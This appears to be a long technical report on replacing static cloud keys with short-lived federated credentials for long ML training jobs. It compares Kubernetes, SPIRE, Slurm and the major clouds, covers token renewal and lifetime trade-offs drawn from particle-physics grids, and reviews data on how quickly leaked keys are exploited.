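Even an exact rule depends on permissions inside the cluster, which an auditor who reads only the AWS settings will miss. A user chooses a pod's service account by naming it in the pod's configuration, so anyone allowed to create pods in `vision` can normally create one that runs as `trainer`. The laboratory should therefore give its most valuable jobs their own namespace and restrict who can start pods there.

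### What vouches for the job in the first place?

Federation replaces a stored key with a signed statement, but the signer needs evidence that it is dealing with the right job. There are several ways to provide this evidence.

On Kubernetes, a program called the kubelet runs on every machine in the cluster and starts the pods there. It gets its own credential when an administrator, or the cloud provider's installation software, adds the machine to the cluster. The kubelet requests each pod's token from the cluster's central server, which signs it. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-1205* specifies that a kubelet may request tokens only for pods on its own machine, and that each token must name its pod. An intruder who takes over `gpu-031` can therefore get tokens for the pods running there, but not for pods on other machines.

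A virtual machine in the cloud can get its identity from the provider, which created the machine and can tell which machine a request comes from. Programs on the machine request a short-lived credential from its metadata server, so no secret has to be stored on the disk beforehand.

The weakness of this method is that every program on the machine can make the same request, so if eight researchers' jobs share a machine, all eight get its permissions. Tafani-Dereeper (2023) writes in *Deep dive into the new Amazon EKS Pod Identity feature* that before 2019 a pod on AWS's Kubernetes service could reach storage only with a permanent key or the machine's role, and calls both highly dangerous. Google's Kubernetes service, GKE, now puts its own metadata server in front of the ordinary one to give each pod credentials for its own account. This doesn't apply to pods that use the host network, which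 share the machine's network connection directly. Some distributed training jobs do this for speed, so a laboratory should check which account those jobs use.

SPIFFE is a standard for naming workloads on any kind of machine, and SPIRE is free software that puts it into practice. A job's name looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://lab.example/vision/trainer`. SPIRE establishes who a job is in two stages:

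1. A SPIRE agent on each machine proves the machine's identity to a central SPIRE server. On a cloud machine it can use a document signed by the provider. On a physical machine it can use a key in a security chip, or a one-time code from an administrator.
2. A job connects to the agent on its machine without presenting any credential. The agent asks the Linux kernel which process is on the other end of the connection, and looks up facts such as its user ID, the path of its program or its Kubernetes service account. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the job receives a certificate or a JSON Web Token with its SPIFFE name.

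An ordinary process can't give the kernel a false user ID, but an intruder with administrator rights on the machine can. The token form also works for federation. *Configuring Workload Identity and GCP Workload Identity Federation with JWTs*, from Teleport, a company that sells access software, shows Google Cloud accepting a SPIFFE name as the subject of a token.

SPIRE requires running another server and an agent on every machine. This is probably not worth the effort for a laboratory that uses only Kubernetes, because Kubernetes already issues suitable tokens. SPIRE is more useful where jobs run on several kinds of systems.

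### What a Slurm cluster on bare metal lacks

Many research clusters run Slurm on physical machines that the institution owns, so they have no cloud metadata server. They also have no equivalent of the pod token. Slurm usually handles internal authentication with the program MUNGE, which relies on a secret that all the cluster's machines share, so an outside service cannot check its messages.

Slurm can issue JSON Web Tokens for its own API, but by default it signs them with a shared secret. AWS accepts only tokens signed with an RSA or ECDSA private key, so it would reject a default Slurm token at the signature check even if an administrator had registered the cluster as an issuer.

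Researchers on these clusters often fall back on the static keys in their home directories. They can also sign in to the cloud through a browser before submitting a job and give the job the resulting temporary credential. This works well for a two-hour job, but a credential with a 12-hour limit expires on the first day of a 30-day run and may expire before the job leaves the queue.

Administrators have better options, but each takes some work. They can install SPIRE agents on the compute nodes and identify jobs by user ID, since Slurm runs each job under the user's Linux account. All of Anna's jobs then share one identity, whether they train the laboratory's best model or test a script. Administrators can also use AWS IAM Roles Anywhere, which exchanges an X.509 certificate from the laboratory's own CA for temporary credentials, but they must then get a certificate to each job safely.

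A laboratory could also build its own small token issuer. Slurm can run a script with administrator rights before each job starts, and that script could request a signed token that names the user, the project and the job number. These tokens would give finer control than user IDs. The cloud would need only the issuer's public keys, which the laboratory could publish in a bucket as Sidero Labs does. But the laboratory would have to write and maintain the issuer, and guard a signing key that could produce a valid token for any job. Running Kubernetes on the physical machines avoids that work, and cloud providers increasingly accept tokens from such clusters. Oracle, for example, describes support for self-managed Kubernetes in its cloud.

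### AWS, Google Cloud and Azure compared

All three large clouds use the same basic exchange, but they set the lifetime of the resulting credential differently. The last column of this table shows when access ends if a job waits until 09:59 to exchange a token that expires at 10:00.

| Cloud and method | Default lifetime | Other lifetimes | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, role for a service account | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours | 10:59 |
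| Google Cloud, direct access | Until the cluster's token expires | Set through the cluster's token | 10:00 |
| Google Cloud, through a Google service account | 1 hour | Up to 12 hours if the organisation allows it | About 10:59 |
| Azure | 60 to 90 minutes, at random | Adjustable by policy in some cases | 10:59 to 11:29 |

Google Cloud's direct method is the strictest, since the job's access ends when the cluster's statement about it expires. According to Google Cloud's *Token types*, nobody can revoke the tokens from this method before they expire, so an administrator who needs to cut off a job at once has to remove its permission on the bucket. Some Google services do not fully support direct access. A job that needs one of them makes a further request and receives a token for a Google service account. The table shows the limits on that token, taken from Google Cloud's *Create short-lived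 credentials for a service account*.

AWS's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, has two methods. The older, from 2019, is the exchange described above. In the newer, EKS Pod Identity, an agent on each machine fetches credentials for the pods. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* shows a pod token that lasts 24 hours and has the Pod Identity service as its audience. The administrator links a service account to a role in a list kept by EKS, instead of writing the cluster's address and the account's name into the role's trust rule.

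Tafani-Dereeper considers the newer method easier to audit, because a single command lists all the links. With the older one, an auditor must find every role that trusts the cluster, read its conditions and work out which pods match. The newer method should therefore make a stray asterisk less likely, or at least easier to find. But it works only on EKS in Amazon's cloud, while the older method also works on clusters that a laboratory runs itself, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS Pod Identity*.

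On GKE, the software in the container requests a credential as it would on any Google Cloud machine, and the GKE metadata server carries out the exchange. The resulting token lasts an hour by default. Google Cloud's default limit is 6,000 exchanges a minute, though an administrator can request more. One 512-pod job stays well below the default limit even if every pod needs its own exchange, but twelve such jobs starting in the same minute would exceed it. Requests can also fail in a pod's first few seconds, so a training script should retry them.

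Azure's identity service, Microsoft Entra ID, acts as the token service. Its standard trust rule specifies one exact issuer, subject and audience, and does not allow wildcards. Administrators therefore have to write more rules, but they cannot admit a whole namespace by accident.

### SentinelOne's move to federation

Most accounts of federation are instructions from companies that sell it. *A Multi-Cloud Framework for Zero-Trust Workload Authentication* (Deochake, Murphy and Gearheart, 2025) describes its use at SentinelOne, the computer security company where all three work. SentinelOne has more than 100 Kubernetes clusters and hundreds of thousands of cloud resources across AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. As is common, it had thousands of static credentials, and the project aimed to replace all those used for connections between programs.

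The design uses the exchange described above in every direction between clouds. A program on Google's Kubernetes service gets a one-hour token with AWS as the audience, and an AWS trust rule names the program's exact namespace and service account. A program on AWS reaches Google Cloud by proving which AWS role it holds.

The paper reports that the average credential lifetime fell from months or years to under 60 minutes, and that the time to set up access between clouds fell from days to minutes. It also reports an estimated 80% reduction in the effort of checking access controls for audits.

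These results are encouraging, but the evidence behind them is thin. The lifetime follows almost directly from the one-hour setting in the configuration. Deochake and colleagues give no baseline or method for the 80% estimate. They write that the framework "enables" the removal of old keys, which is weaker than saying it happened, and they don't say how many the company had deleted. They include configurations for AWS and Google Cloud but none for Azure, and they report no count of security incidents before and after. The workloads belong to a security product, so the paper doesn't cover training jobs that run for weeks.

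The paper supports its case with a formula. It takes the risk of the old system to be proportional to

number of keys × lifetime × damage per key

and the risk of the new one to be proportional to

number of authentications × lifetime × damage per token

and concludes that risk falls by several orders of magnitude. The invented laboratory shows why this doesn't follow. One storage key that lasts a year contributes 1 × 8,760 hours. If 512 containers each fetch a one-hour credential for 30 days, they contribute 512 × 720 = 368,640 hours, which is 42 times as much. Federation is not really 42 times riskier. The formula counts the static key once although all 512 containers hold a copy, and it adds up tokens that mostly expired long ago. But it can't support a claim about orders of magnitude without a measurement of the damage per token, and the paper has none.

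One of the published configurations is also weaker than it looks. The Google Cloud rule for programs on AWS requires an identity that ends in the role's name followed by `pegasus-sa`, apparently the name of a service account. In AWS, that last part is the session name, which the program requesting the credential chooses, so any program that may use the role could write `pegasus-sa` there. The protection therefore comes from the AWS rule that decides who may use the role, and a laboratory that copies the configuration should make that rule exact.

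Despite these gaps, the study is useful evidence that a company can run federation across more than 100 clusters and several clouds.

### Federation reaches AI services

Training jobs increasingly call commercial AI models, for example to grade a model's answers or write practice problems. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced general availability of federation for such calls on 17 June 2026, covering all Claude API endpoints.

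An administrator registers the cluster as an issuer, creates a service account at Anthropic, and writes a rule that connects the two. A rule for the laboratory could accept only the subject `system:serviceaccount:vision:trainer` with an audience reserved for Anthropic. The job sends its cluster token and the rule's ID, and receives an access token. Anthropic's software libraries do this automatically. The rule must check something besides the audience, which prevents the worst mistake with shared issuers. The subject pattern may still end in an asterisk, so `system:serviceaccount:vision:train*` would also admit an account called `trainee-sandbox`.

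Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* sets the token's lifetime to the lifetime in the rule or twice the time left on the cluster's token, whichever is shorter. The rule's lifetime can be anything from a minute to a day, and is an hour by default. A job that exchanges its cluster token at 09:59, one minute before expiry, gets access until 10:01. That is close to Google Cloud's direct method and much stricter than AWS.

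By default, the new token has the same permissions as an API key for the same workspace, so a thief could do just as much with it until it expired. But the laboratory gets a better record, because Anthropic logs each exchange and request under the service account. Anthropic also notes that federation is only as secure as the identity provider that signs the tokens.

Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Azure sell access to commercial models through their own clouds, and a job can call those models with the same kind of short-lived credential it uses for storage, instead of a static key.

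Model hubs and experiment trackers still rely more on stored keys than cloud storage does. Automated uploads to Hugging Face depend on a static token. Weights & Biases lets enterprise customers log in with a signed token from their own identity provider, but Mila's researchers still use API keys. A laboratory that federates access to its storage may therefore still have hundreds of tracker keys and hub tokens in home directories.

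### Old keys that stay in use

A job may not use federation even after it is set up, because cloud software looks for credentials in a fixed order and uses the first it finds. In a pod that used EKS Pod Identity, Tafani-Dereeper found that AWS's Python library checked nine other places, starting with the environment variables and including the plaintext credentials file, before it requested credentials from the agent on the machine. If Anna's job inherits an old `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and its secret, it will keep using them, and no error will alert her.

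Anthropic's libraries treat the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` the same way. Anthropic recommends setting up federation while the old key is still in place, then removing the key from every container, script and stored secret, and running `ant auth status` inside the job to see which credential it uses. An administrator should revoke the key only after these steps. This order avoids an interruption, but a laboratory that stops before revoking the key still has the risk of a permanent key despite the work of setting up federation.

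An administrator can also block the creation of new static keys. Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* describes a setting, `iam.disableServiceAccountKeyCreation`, that does this for service accounts in the projects it covers. Someone still has to find and delete the keys that already exist.

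## What happens when a job outlives its credentials?

The invented laboratory's training job runs for 720 hours, and the credentials it gets through federation typically last one hour. The cluster has to replace them hundreds of times, and if a replacement fails, the job can lose access to its storage. Universities have long dealt with this problem in Kerberos, a login system that gives users temporary proofs of identity called tickets. Particle physicists have worked on it since 2017, while replacing certificates that last days with tokens that last minutes or hours.

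### How jobs lose access

A credential can expire before the job starts, for example when a user gives a Slurm job a 12-hour cloud credential and the job waits in the queue overnight. The same problem occurs on the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), the network of computing centres that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider. WLCG's *Token Lifetime for Queued Scenarios* (2025) describes jobs that wait for hours or days and then run for hours or days, while access tokens last for minutes.

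A job can also lose access partway through without stopping. On the Slurm cluster at Delft University of Technology, a Kerberos ticket lasts at most ten hours, and users need a valid one to open their own files. The university's user guide, *Kerberos*, warns that programs get "Permission denied" errors once the ticket has expired for good, but keep running until the user ends them. For a training job, this could be worse than a crash. If the script only logs the failed checkpoint and carries on, the job may train for another week without saving anything, and a hardware fault would then destroy that work. A safer script keeps the checkpoint on a local disk, alerts somebody and tries the upload again.

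In other cases the cluster renews the token but the program keeps using the old one. Kubernetes puts each new token in the same file, so a program that reads the file only at startup never gets the replacement. ncsibra (2021), in *Kubernetes*, reported this bug in Fluent Bit, a program that collects logs, after Amazon's Kubernetes service began to use expiring tokens by default. According to the documentation for rsyslog, another logging program, lookups then fail with HTTP error 401 ("unauthorised") until somebody restarts the process. Neither program trains models, but a data loader that connects to storage with a token it read at startup would fail in the same way, and a ten-minute test would not reveal the problem.

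AWS also limits role chaining, in which a job uses one role's credentials to assume a second role. A role's credentials can normally last up to 12 hours, but chained credentials last an hour at most, according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*. The laboratory would hit this limit if its checkpoint bucket belonged to a second AWS account that the job could reach only through its first role. If an administrator asked for 12 hours there, the request would fail rather than return a shorter session, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site.

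GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* describes a bug in its software for running automated builds and tests. Jobs with time limits over an hour could not upload their cached files because the software requested too long a session from AWS. Even a job that finished in five minutes could fail if its time limit was two hours. GitLab fixed this by requesting no more than an hour. AWS now grants the credential, but a program that fetches it at the start of a two-hour job still has to renew it before uploading anything at the end.

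### Renewing credentials while the job runs

The simplest solution to the queue problem is to fetch the credential when the job starts, not when the researcher submits the job. This works if the job can prove its own identity, as a Kubernetes pod can. *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs*, a help page from the automation software vendor Spacelift, similarly recommends having the machine that runs the job obtain the AWS role itself. This avoids the one-hour limit on chained roles that applies when Spacelift's own servers obtain the role.

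Credentials are harder to renew for a job that runs under its user's identity, because the user may have gone home by the time it starts. On a Kerberos mailing list, Allbery (2009) recommended `krenew`, a program that renews tickets in the background, but not for batch systems, where a job starts some time after the user has logged in. Delft addresses this by keeping a copy of the ticket with Slurm. Users renew that copy with the command `auks -a` while their jobs are waiting or running.

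Even then, TU Delft lets users renew a ticket for only seven days before they must enter their password again. Anna would have to do that at least four times during a 30-day job, and TU Delft suggests setting a twice-weekly reminder. According to MIT CSAIL's *Long-Running and Uninterrupted Sessions*, the computer science laboratory's `longjob` tool renews tickets for a Slurm job for up to 16 days in most cases, which is also too short for Anna's job.

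Delft also lets users avoid entering a password every week by installing a keytab, a file containing a secret key. The cluster then renews the user's ticket until she changes her password, which she must do at least every six months. This keeps the job running, but the keytab is itself a static credential. MIT CSAIL forbids a cruder version, a script that reads the user's password from a plain-text file.

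Kubernetes renews tokens without involving the user. The kubelet on each machine starts trying to replace a token once it has used up 80% of its lifetime or is 24 hours old, whichever comes first, according to the guide *Kubernetes service account tokens*.

Programs have to reread the token file before their current token expires. The Kubernetes 1.21 release notes, as quoted by a user on GitHub, recommend rereading it once a minute. By default, rsyslog rereads it once an hour, which is too slow for a one-hour token. If rsyslog reads a token at 10:00 that the kubelet fetched at 09:48, the token expires at 10:48, but the next scheduled read is at 11:00. Rsyslog avoids 12 minutes of failures only because it also rereads the file and retries once whenever it gets a 401 error, and training software needs a similar safeguard.

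### The numbers for a 30-day job

If the kubelet replaces a one-hour token after 80% of its lifetime, each container gets a new one every 48 minutes, or 0.8 hours:

renewals per container = 720 ÷ 0.8 = 900

renewals for the whole job = 900 × 512 = 460,800

Now suppose that one renewal in a million fails and that nothing tries again. The chance of at least one failure during the job is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^460,800 ≈ 37%

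One failure may be enough to stop everything, because the containers in a large training job usually compute each step together and wait for the slowest. The same calculation for other lifetimes gives:

| Token lifetime | Renewals for the whole job | Chance of at least one failure, without retries | Time left for retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1,382,400 | 75% | 4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 460,800 | 37% | 12 minutes |
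| 3 hours | 153,600 | 14% | 36 minutes |
| 24 hours | 18,944 | 2% | 4 hours 48 minutes |

These figures cover only the cluster's own tokens. The AWS credentials that each container gets in exchange also expire, and renewing them nearly doubles the number of requests.

Retries remove almost all of this risk. When the kubelet first requests a replacement, the old token still has 12 minutes left. If the kubelet retries once a minute, a dozen attempts would have to fail in a row, which is practically impossible if the failures are unrelated. Failures are related when the identity service goes down, but if the outage lasts less than 12 minutes, every container can still get a new token before its old one expires.

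Suppose instead that the service is down from 10:00 to 10:20. A container due for renewal at 10:05 has a token that works until 10:17, so it goes without one for three minutes. A container due at 10:10 has a token that works until 10:22, so it keeps its access. Only containers due in the first eight minutes lose access. If renewals are spread evenly over the 48-minute cycle, that is one container in six, or about 85. If all 512 containers renew together, there is a one-in-six chance that they all lose access; otherwise, none do. Spreading out the renewals avoids a burst of requests to the identity service, but makes a 20-minute outage nearly certain to affect part of the job. That matters only if the affected containers need storage while they have no token.

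If the software allows it, an administrator can set tokens to renew after 30 minutes instead of 48. This takes 1,440 requests per container, but the job can then survive outages of up to half an hour. Each token still expires after an hour, so a thief can't use a stolen one for any longer than before.

Anthropic's libraries first try to renew an access token two minutes before it expires. If that fails, they keep using the old token, but a failed attempt in the last 30 seconds produces an error. Calls to Claude can therefore be interrupted if renewal keeps failing for more than about 90 seconds. A job that uses Claude to grade answers should wait and retry instead of crashing.

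### Token lifetimes in particle physics

Physicists' jobs traditionally carried proxy certificates, which are temporary X.509 certificates signed with the user's permanent key. Each proxy travels with the job, together with its own private key. *Coffea-Casa* (2023), which describes a system for analysing physics data, explains that proxies generally had long lifetimes so that they would remain valid for the whole analysis. At CMS, one of the largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, they last a week. A thief who copies a proxy and its private key can act as the user until the proxy expires.

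The WLCG published rules for the replacement tokens in 2019. They distinguish access tokens, which a job presents to storage, from refresh tokens, which only serve to get new access tokens from the issuer. The rules recommend a lifetime of 20 minutes for access tokens and set a maximum of six hours. The working group did not expect to be able to revoke access tokens, so it wanted them to expire before an administrator could react to a theft. Refresh tokens could last ten days, or 30 at most, because the issuer can revoke them.

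In practice, physicists have chosen lifetimes longer than 20 minutes. Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, has used three-hour access tokens for jobs from all the experiments it hosts. Dykstra, Altunay and colleagues write in *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025) that these tokens have to be short-lived because they are spread widely among jobs, where they are most likely to be stolen. But Fermilab did not go below three hours, because its staff need time to step in when a service has a problem.

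CMS is aiming for tokens that last one hour. Bockelman, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *CMS Token Transition* that its token service must then be available 99.7% of the time, which allows about 26 hours of downtime a year. With week-long tokens, the service could be down for up to a few days a year. The length of each outage also matters. The invented laboratory's job could continue through 130 outages of just under 12 minutes each, but a single 26-hour outage would cut it off from storage.

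Short credential lifetimes can also cause outages. In February 2024 the WLCG tested its systems with many millions of file transfers, some of which waited in a queue for days. Dack, Agostini and colleagues report in *WLCG transition from X.509 to Tokens* that token exchanges and renewals overloaded both the transfer service and some experiments' token issuers.

ATLAS, another large experiment at the collider, responded by giving its transfer tokens a lifetime of several days and not renewing them, but each covers only one file. A thief could use such a token for some time but do little damage, according to CERN's *Token Transition update* (2024). CMS still renews its tokens, but each covers a whole dataset. The amount of data that each CMS token covers affects the load much more than its lifetime does. Bockelman and colleagues estimate that CMS would need over six million tokens a day if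 each covered one file, but 50,000 if each covered a dataset and lasted an hour. Lengthening the lifetime to a week would reduce the number only to 40,000.

The drawback is that CMS tokens are more useful to a thief. According to *Introduction and News* (Ellis and Elmsheuser, 2026), a CMS token can read any file at any site, while an ATLAS token can write only one specific file. The laboratory could borrow from both designs by issuing a credential that lasts for days but can only add new checkpoints to one folder. The credential would survive a long outage, and a thief could not use it to download the weights. The job would then need a broader, short-lived credential only when it had to read a checkpoint after a crash.

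The several-day ATLAS tokens far exceed the six-hour maximum of 2019. Litmaath (2025), in *Progress in the WLCG Transition to Tokens*, reports that the WLCG revised its rules that September, with more realistic lifetimes for different uses. He also warns that an outage of the token issuer may have immediate effects, and that each issuer's database is a single point of failure. Experiments can instead issue high-volume tokens themselves, as ALICE has done for two decades with its own kind of token and as ATLAS has tested. Transfers then no longer depend on a central issuer, but the experiment has another signing key to protect. Dack and colleagues report a test in which an issuer supplied 900 sets of tokens a second, so even 512 containers renewing together should not overload a well-built service.

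Physicists now consider identity service outages about as serious a risk as token theft. *Results from the Token Usage Risk Assessment* (Doidge, 2026) scores each risk by multiplying its impact by its likelihood, both rated from one to five. An unavailable identity service scores 6, and leaked or forged tokens score 8. A working group set these scores by judgement over 17 meetings, not by counting incidents, so the difference between 6 and 8 means little.

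### Where the long-lived secret goes

Automatic renewal needs some credential that lasts longer than the ones it renews. Fermilab keeps that credential away from the jobs:

1. The first time a researcher needs a token for an experiment, she signs in through a browser. The issuer returns a refresh token that lasts four weeks and is renewable without limit.
2. The refresh token stays on a secured server that runs Vault, a program for storing secrets.
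3. Vault issues tokens of its own, which authorise requests to use the stored refresh token. One that lasts four weeks goes to HTCondor, the scheduler, and one that lasts seven days goes to the machine from which she submits jobs.
4. HTCondor uses its vault token to obtain three-hour access tokens and sends fresh ones to her jobs as they run.

When the seven-day token expires, she can get another with Kerberos, without opening a browser.

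Robot accounts can't sign in through a browser, so an operator signs in once for each account. *A Managed Tokens Service for Securely Keeping and Distributing Grid Tokens* (Bhat and Dykstra, 2025) describes a separate service that then takes over. It stores non-expiring Kerberos keys on one secure server, and uses them to renew vault tokens and copy those tokens to the experiments' machines. The service sends an alert after three failed attempts in a row to copy a token, so that people aren't alerted to every brief fault. Bhat and Dykstra, who built the service, report that it has run since November 2022 with very few major issues.

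Fermilab therefore still has long-lived secrets, but it has moved them to a safer place. If the laboratory gave all 512 containers a renewable refresh token, an intruder in any one of them could keep obtaining access until somebody noticed and revoked it. Under Fermilab's design, the intruder gets only an access token that stops working within three hours, though he can collect new ones for as long as he remains in the container. The refresh token is on a server that is much easier to protect than hundreds of compute nodes, because it doesn't run researchers' code and few people need to log in to it. The WLCG's 2019 rules recommend the same separation, with refresh tokens on central services and only access tokens in long jobs.

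An intruder who takes over the Vault server can get every user's refresh tokens at once. Submission machines need protection too, because somebody who steals a seven-day vault token from one can request new access tokens for up to a week, even though each access token lasts only three hours.

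## How much harm does a shorter lifetime prevent?

A stolen credential is useless to a thief who first tries it after it expires. The benefit of a shorter lifetime therefore depends on how long thieves wait, which can range from half a minute to several years.

### A simple model of theft and expiry

Suppose a credential has a lifetime T, a thief steals it at a random moment during that lifetime, and the thief first uses it after a delay d. The time left at the theft is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The credential still works if more than d is left, so:

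chance that it still works = 1 − d/T when d is below T, and zero otherwise

With a delay of five minutes, a 24-hour credential still works 1 − 5/1,440 = 99.7% of the time and a one-hour credential 1 − 5/60 = 92% of the time. Cutting the lifetime from a day to an hour therefore stops only about 8 more thefts in every 100. After a week neither credential works, but a static key still does unless someone has revoked it. Here is the same calculation for other delays:

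| Delay before first use | 1-hour credential | 24-hour credential | 30-day credential | Static key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 97.5% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 99.7% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 37 minutes | 38% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 0 | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 week | 0 | 0 | 77% | 100% |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The lifetime also limits how much a thief can do. When stolen, a one-hour credential has 30 minutes left on average, and a 24-hour credential has 12 hours. Suppose the invented laboratory's latest checkpoint is one terabyte, split into many files that each need a new request. At one gigabit per second the download takes about 2 hours 13 minutes, so a thief with a single one-hour credential can't finish it. A thief who starts at once with a 24-hour credential can finish 91% of the time. But at ten gigabits per second the download takes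 13 minutes, and a thief who starts at once with a one-hour credential can finish 78% of the time.

### When the assumptions fail

Early renewal can leave a thief more time to use a stolen credential. The kubelet replaces a one-hour Kubernetes token after 48 minutes, so the token in the file always has at least 12 minutes left. A thief who needs five minutes therefore always succeeds, compared with 92% of the time if the theft came at a random point in the token's full hour. One who needs 37 minutes succeeds 48% of the time instead of 38%. Renewing after 30 minutes helps the job survive outages but raises the average time left from 36 minutes to 45.

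T also has to cover everything the thief can get with the credential, including the extra hour of AWS access that a Kubernetes token can provide.

The model also assumes a single theft, but an intruder who stays on the machine can keep collecting new credentials. CERN's *Computer Security* (2025) describes a site in the Large Hadron Collider's computing grid where attackers controlled dozens of servers for months and mined cryptocurrency on them. One-hour tokens would have given that site little protection. A thief can also use a minute of access to set up another way in, which stays open after the original credential expires.

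Finally, how long thieves wait before using a stolen credential may depend on how long it lasts. Most thieves today deal with keys that last for years, so they can wait a month before trying one. If most credentials expired within an hour, slow thieves would have a reason to act sooner. Short lifetimes may therefore lose some of their protective effect as more organisations adopt them.

### Leaked keys that still work years later

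The best evidence on slow theft comes from companies that search public code for secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The company also retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026.

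The share is higher for more recent leaks: 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025, according to GitGuardian. These figures suggest that owners who don't replace a leaked secret within about a year rarely do so later. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of breaking whatever depends on the old key. The company sent 2.5 million warning emails in 2025, so not knowing about the leak can't be the only reason.

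GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets. It does not say how many secrets it retested, and it can retest only those for services it knows how to query. It estimates that about 10% of the valid secrets could do little damage.

The share was even higher for AWS keys in a test by Truffle Security, which also sells scanning tools. Its *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% of 10,616 keys still worked when the company retested them on 10 August 2026. All of them had worked when the company first found them in public places over the previous four years. The largest source in its wider collection was Hugging Face, where 3,394 public datasets contained 8,482 different working AWS keys. Most of these datasets were copies of public code repackaged for training models.

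Truffle Security could read the exact creation date of 2,903 keys that still worked. Half were more than five years old, and only 25 were less than 30 days old. If AWS keys expired after 30 days, more than 99% of them would have stopped working automatically. A one-month lifetime therefore protects against slow theft almost as well as a one-hour lifetime.

These percentages overstate the harm from old keys. Among accounts whose spending Truffle Security could read, the median AWS bill for July 2026 was three cents, and the company thinks the typical leaked key belongs to an abandoned experiment. Thieves are more likely to use a key to a busy account, and its owner is then more likely to notice. Even so, 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's AWS account.

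Some leaked credentials expire, which allows a comparison with the 64% figure. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys and matched 4.5% of them, or about 45,000, to trusted HTTPS certificates. About half of these keys had a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid. Action by the owners explains little of this drop, since fewer than 10% of the organisations that GitGuardian contacted replied. The comparison is rough, because the leaks happened at different times and one key can have several certificates. Still, it suggests that expiry limits the harm from a leak even when owners ignore warnings.

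AI companies leak secrets as well. In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz published the results of a search for leaks from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. It confirmed leaks at 65% of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*. (That would be 32.5 companies, so Wiz either rounded the figure or left some companies out.) One company with no public repositories and only 14 members had leaked secrets, while another with 60 public repositories had not.

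Wiz searched more thoroughly than most scanners do. It covered full commit histories, forks (copies of a repository that other users make) and deleted forks, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. A key in a deleted fork may go unnoticed for years, and a thief who then finds it can use it if it still works. Expert Insights' *Top AI Companies Are Leaking API Secrets On GitHub, Says Wiz* (2025) lists keys for Weights & Biases and Hugging Face among the finds. Researchers in the invented laboratory keep the same kinds of keys in their home directories.

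Wiz sells protection against such leaks, and 50 well-known companies are a small and unusual sample. The news reports also don't include how long the secrets had been public, so the study supports the claim that AI companies leak keys but not any particular value of d. GitGuardian found similar leaks in a much larger sample, with 1.28 million leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, an increase of 81%. Leaks of Weights & Biases keys more than doubled.

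Keys leak on public web pages as well as in code repositories. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study, found 1,748 valid keys for 14 services on such pages, including some belonging to major banks. It also describes the 2016 breach at Uber, in which attackers found an AWS key in code on GitHub and got the private data of 57 million users.

### Decoy keys and the fastest thieves

Researchers measure fast theft by planting decoys, which are working keys that give access to nothing valuable and alert their owner when somebody uses them.

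Clutch Security, a company that recommends temporary identities in place of permanent keys, left AWS keys on more than a dozen websites. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that the keys were first used within minutes on some sites and after days on others. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which the company put one key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories and made them public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. Nobody reached the keys in the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds.

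Both tests measured from when the key became public, so their delays include the time someone took to find it. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) measured the delay in the model more directly, from when a thief read the key to when someone used it. The decoys were in configuration files on a server that looked like badly secured AI infrastructure.

| Where the key was | Delay before first use | Source |
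|---|---|---|
| Exposed files on a server | 30 to 105 seconds after the theft in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh | CyberDesserts |
| GitHub repository that had just become public | 6 minutes at the earliest, usually about 8 | Codatus |
| GitHub, Docker Hub | A few minutes | Help Net Security |
| PyPI, Pastebin, Postman Community | Several hours | Help Net Security |
| GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit and others | 1 to 5 days | Help Net Security |
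| npm, private GitHub Gists | No use during the test | Help Net Security |

A one-hour credential posted on GitHub has an 87% chance of still working eight minutes later, and a 24-hour one has a 99.4% chance. Neither would have worked on Reddit, where the first use came after at least a day. Credentials posted on GitHub are used sooner partly because anyone can list its new public repositories in real time, as Unit 42, a security company's research team, points out.

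Lifetimes much shorter than an hour don't help much against the fastest thieves. With a delay of 90 seconds, AWS's minimum lifetime of 15 minutes still leaves the thief a 90% chance, and the job has to renew its credentials four times as often as with a one-hour lifetime. To cut the chance to 50%, the laboratory would need credentials that last three minutes.

Shorter lifetimes do help limit later use of a stolen credential. In one of the CyberDesserts cases, the thief's software first used the key after 74 seconds and then spent about six minutes testing which AWS services it could reach. Other machines were still trying a different stolen key at least 17 hours after CyberDesserts shut the server down. In the Codatus test, 38 of 139 uses came after the repository was private again. A one-hour credential would have expired long before the 17 hours were up, so anyone who received it second-hand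 the next day could not have used it.

However, the delay before real damage is probably somewhat longer than the times in the table, because first use is not always abuse. Of the 139 uses that Codatus recorded, 126 came from two machines that only checked whether the key worked, 8 from a machine running a well-known security scanner, and just 5 from someone exploring the account. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks on the internet, found that almost all the attempts on its GitHub decoys came from a single company.

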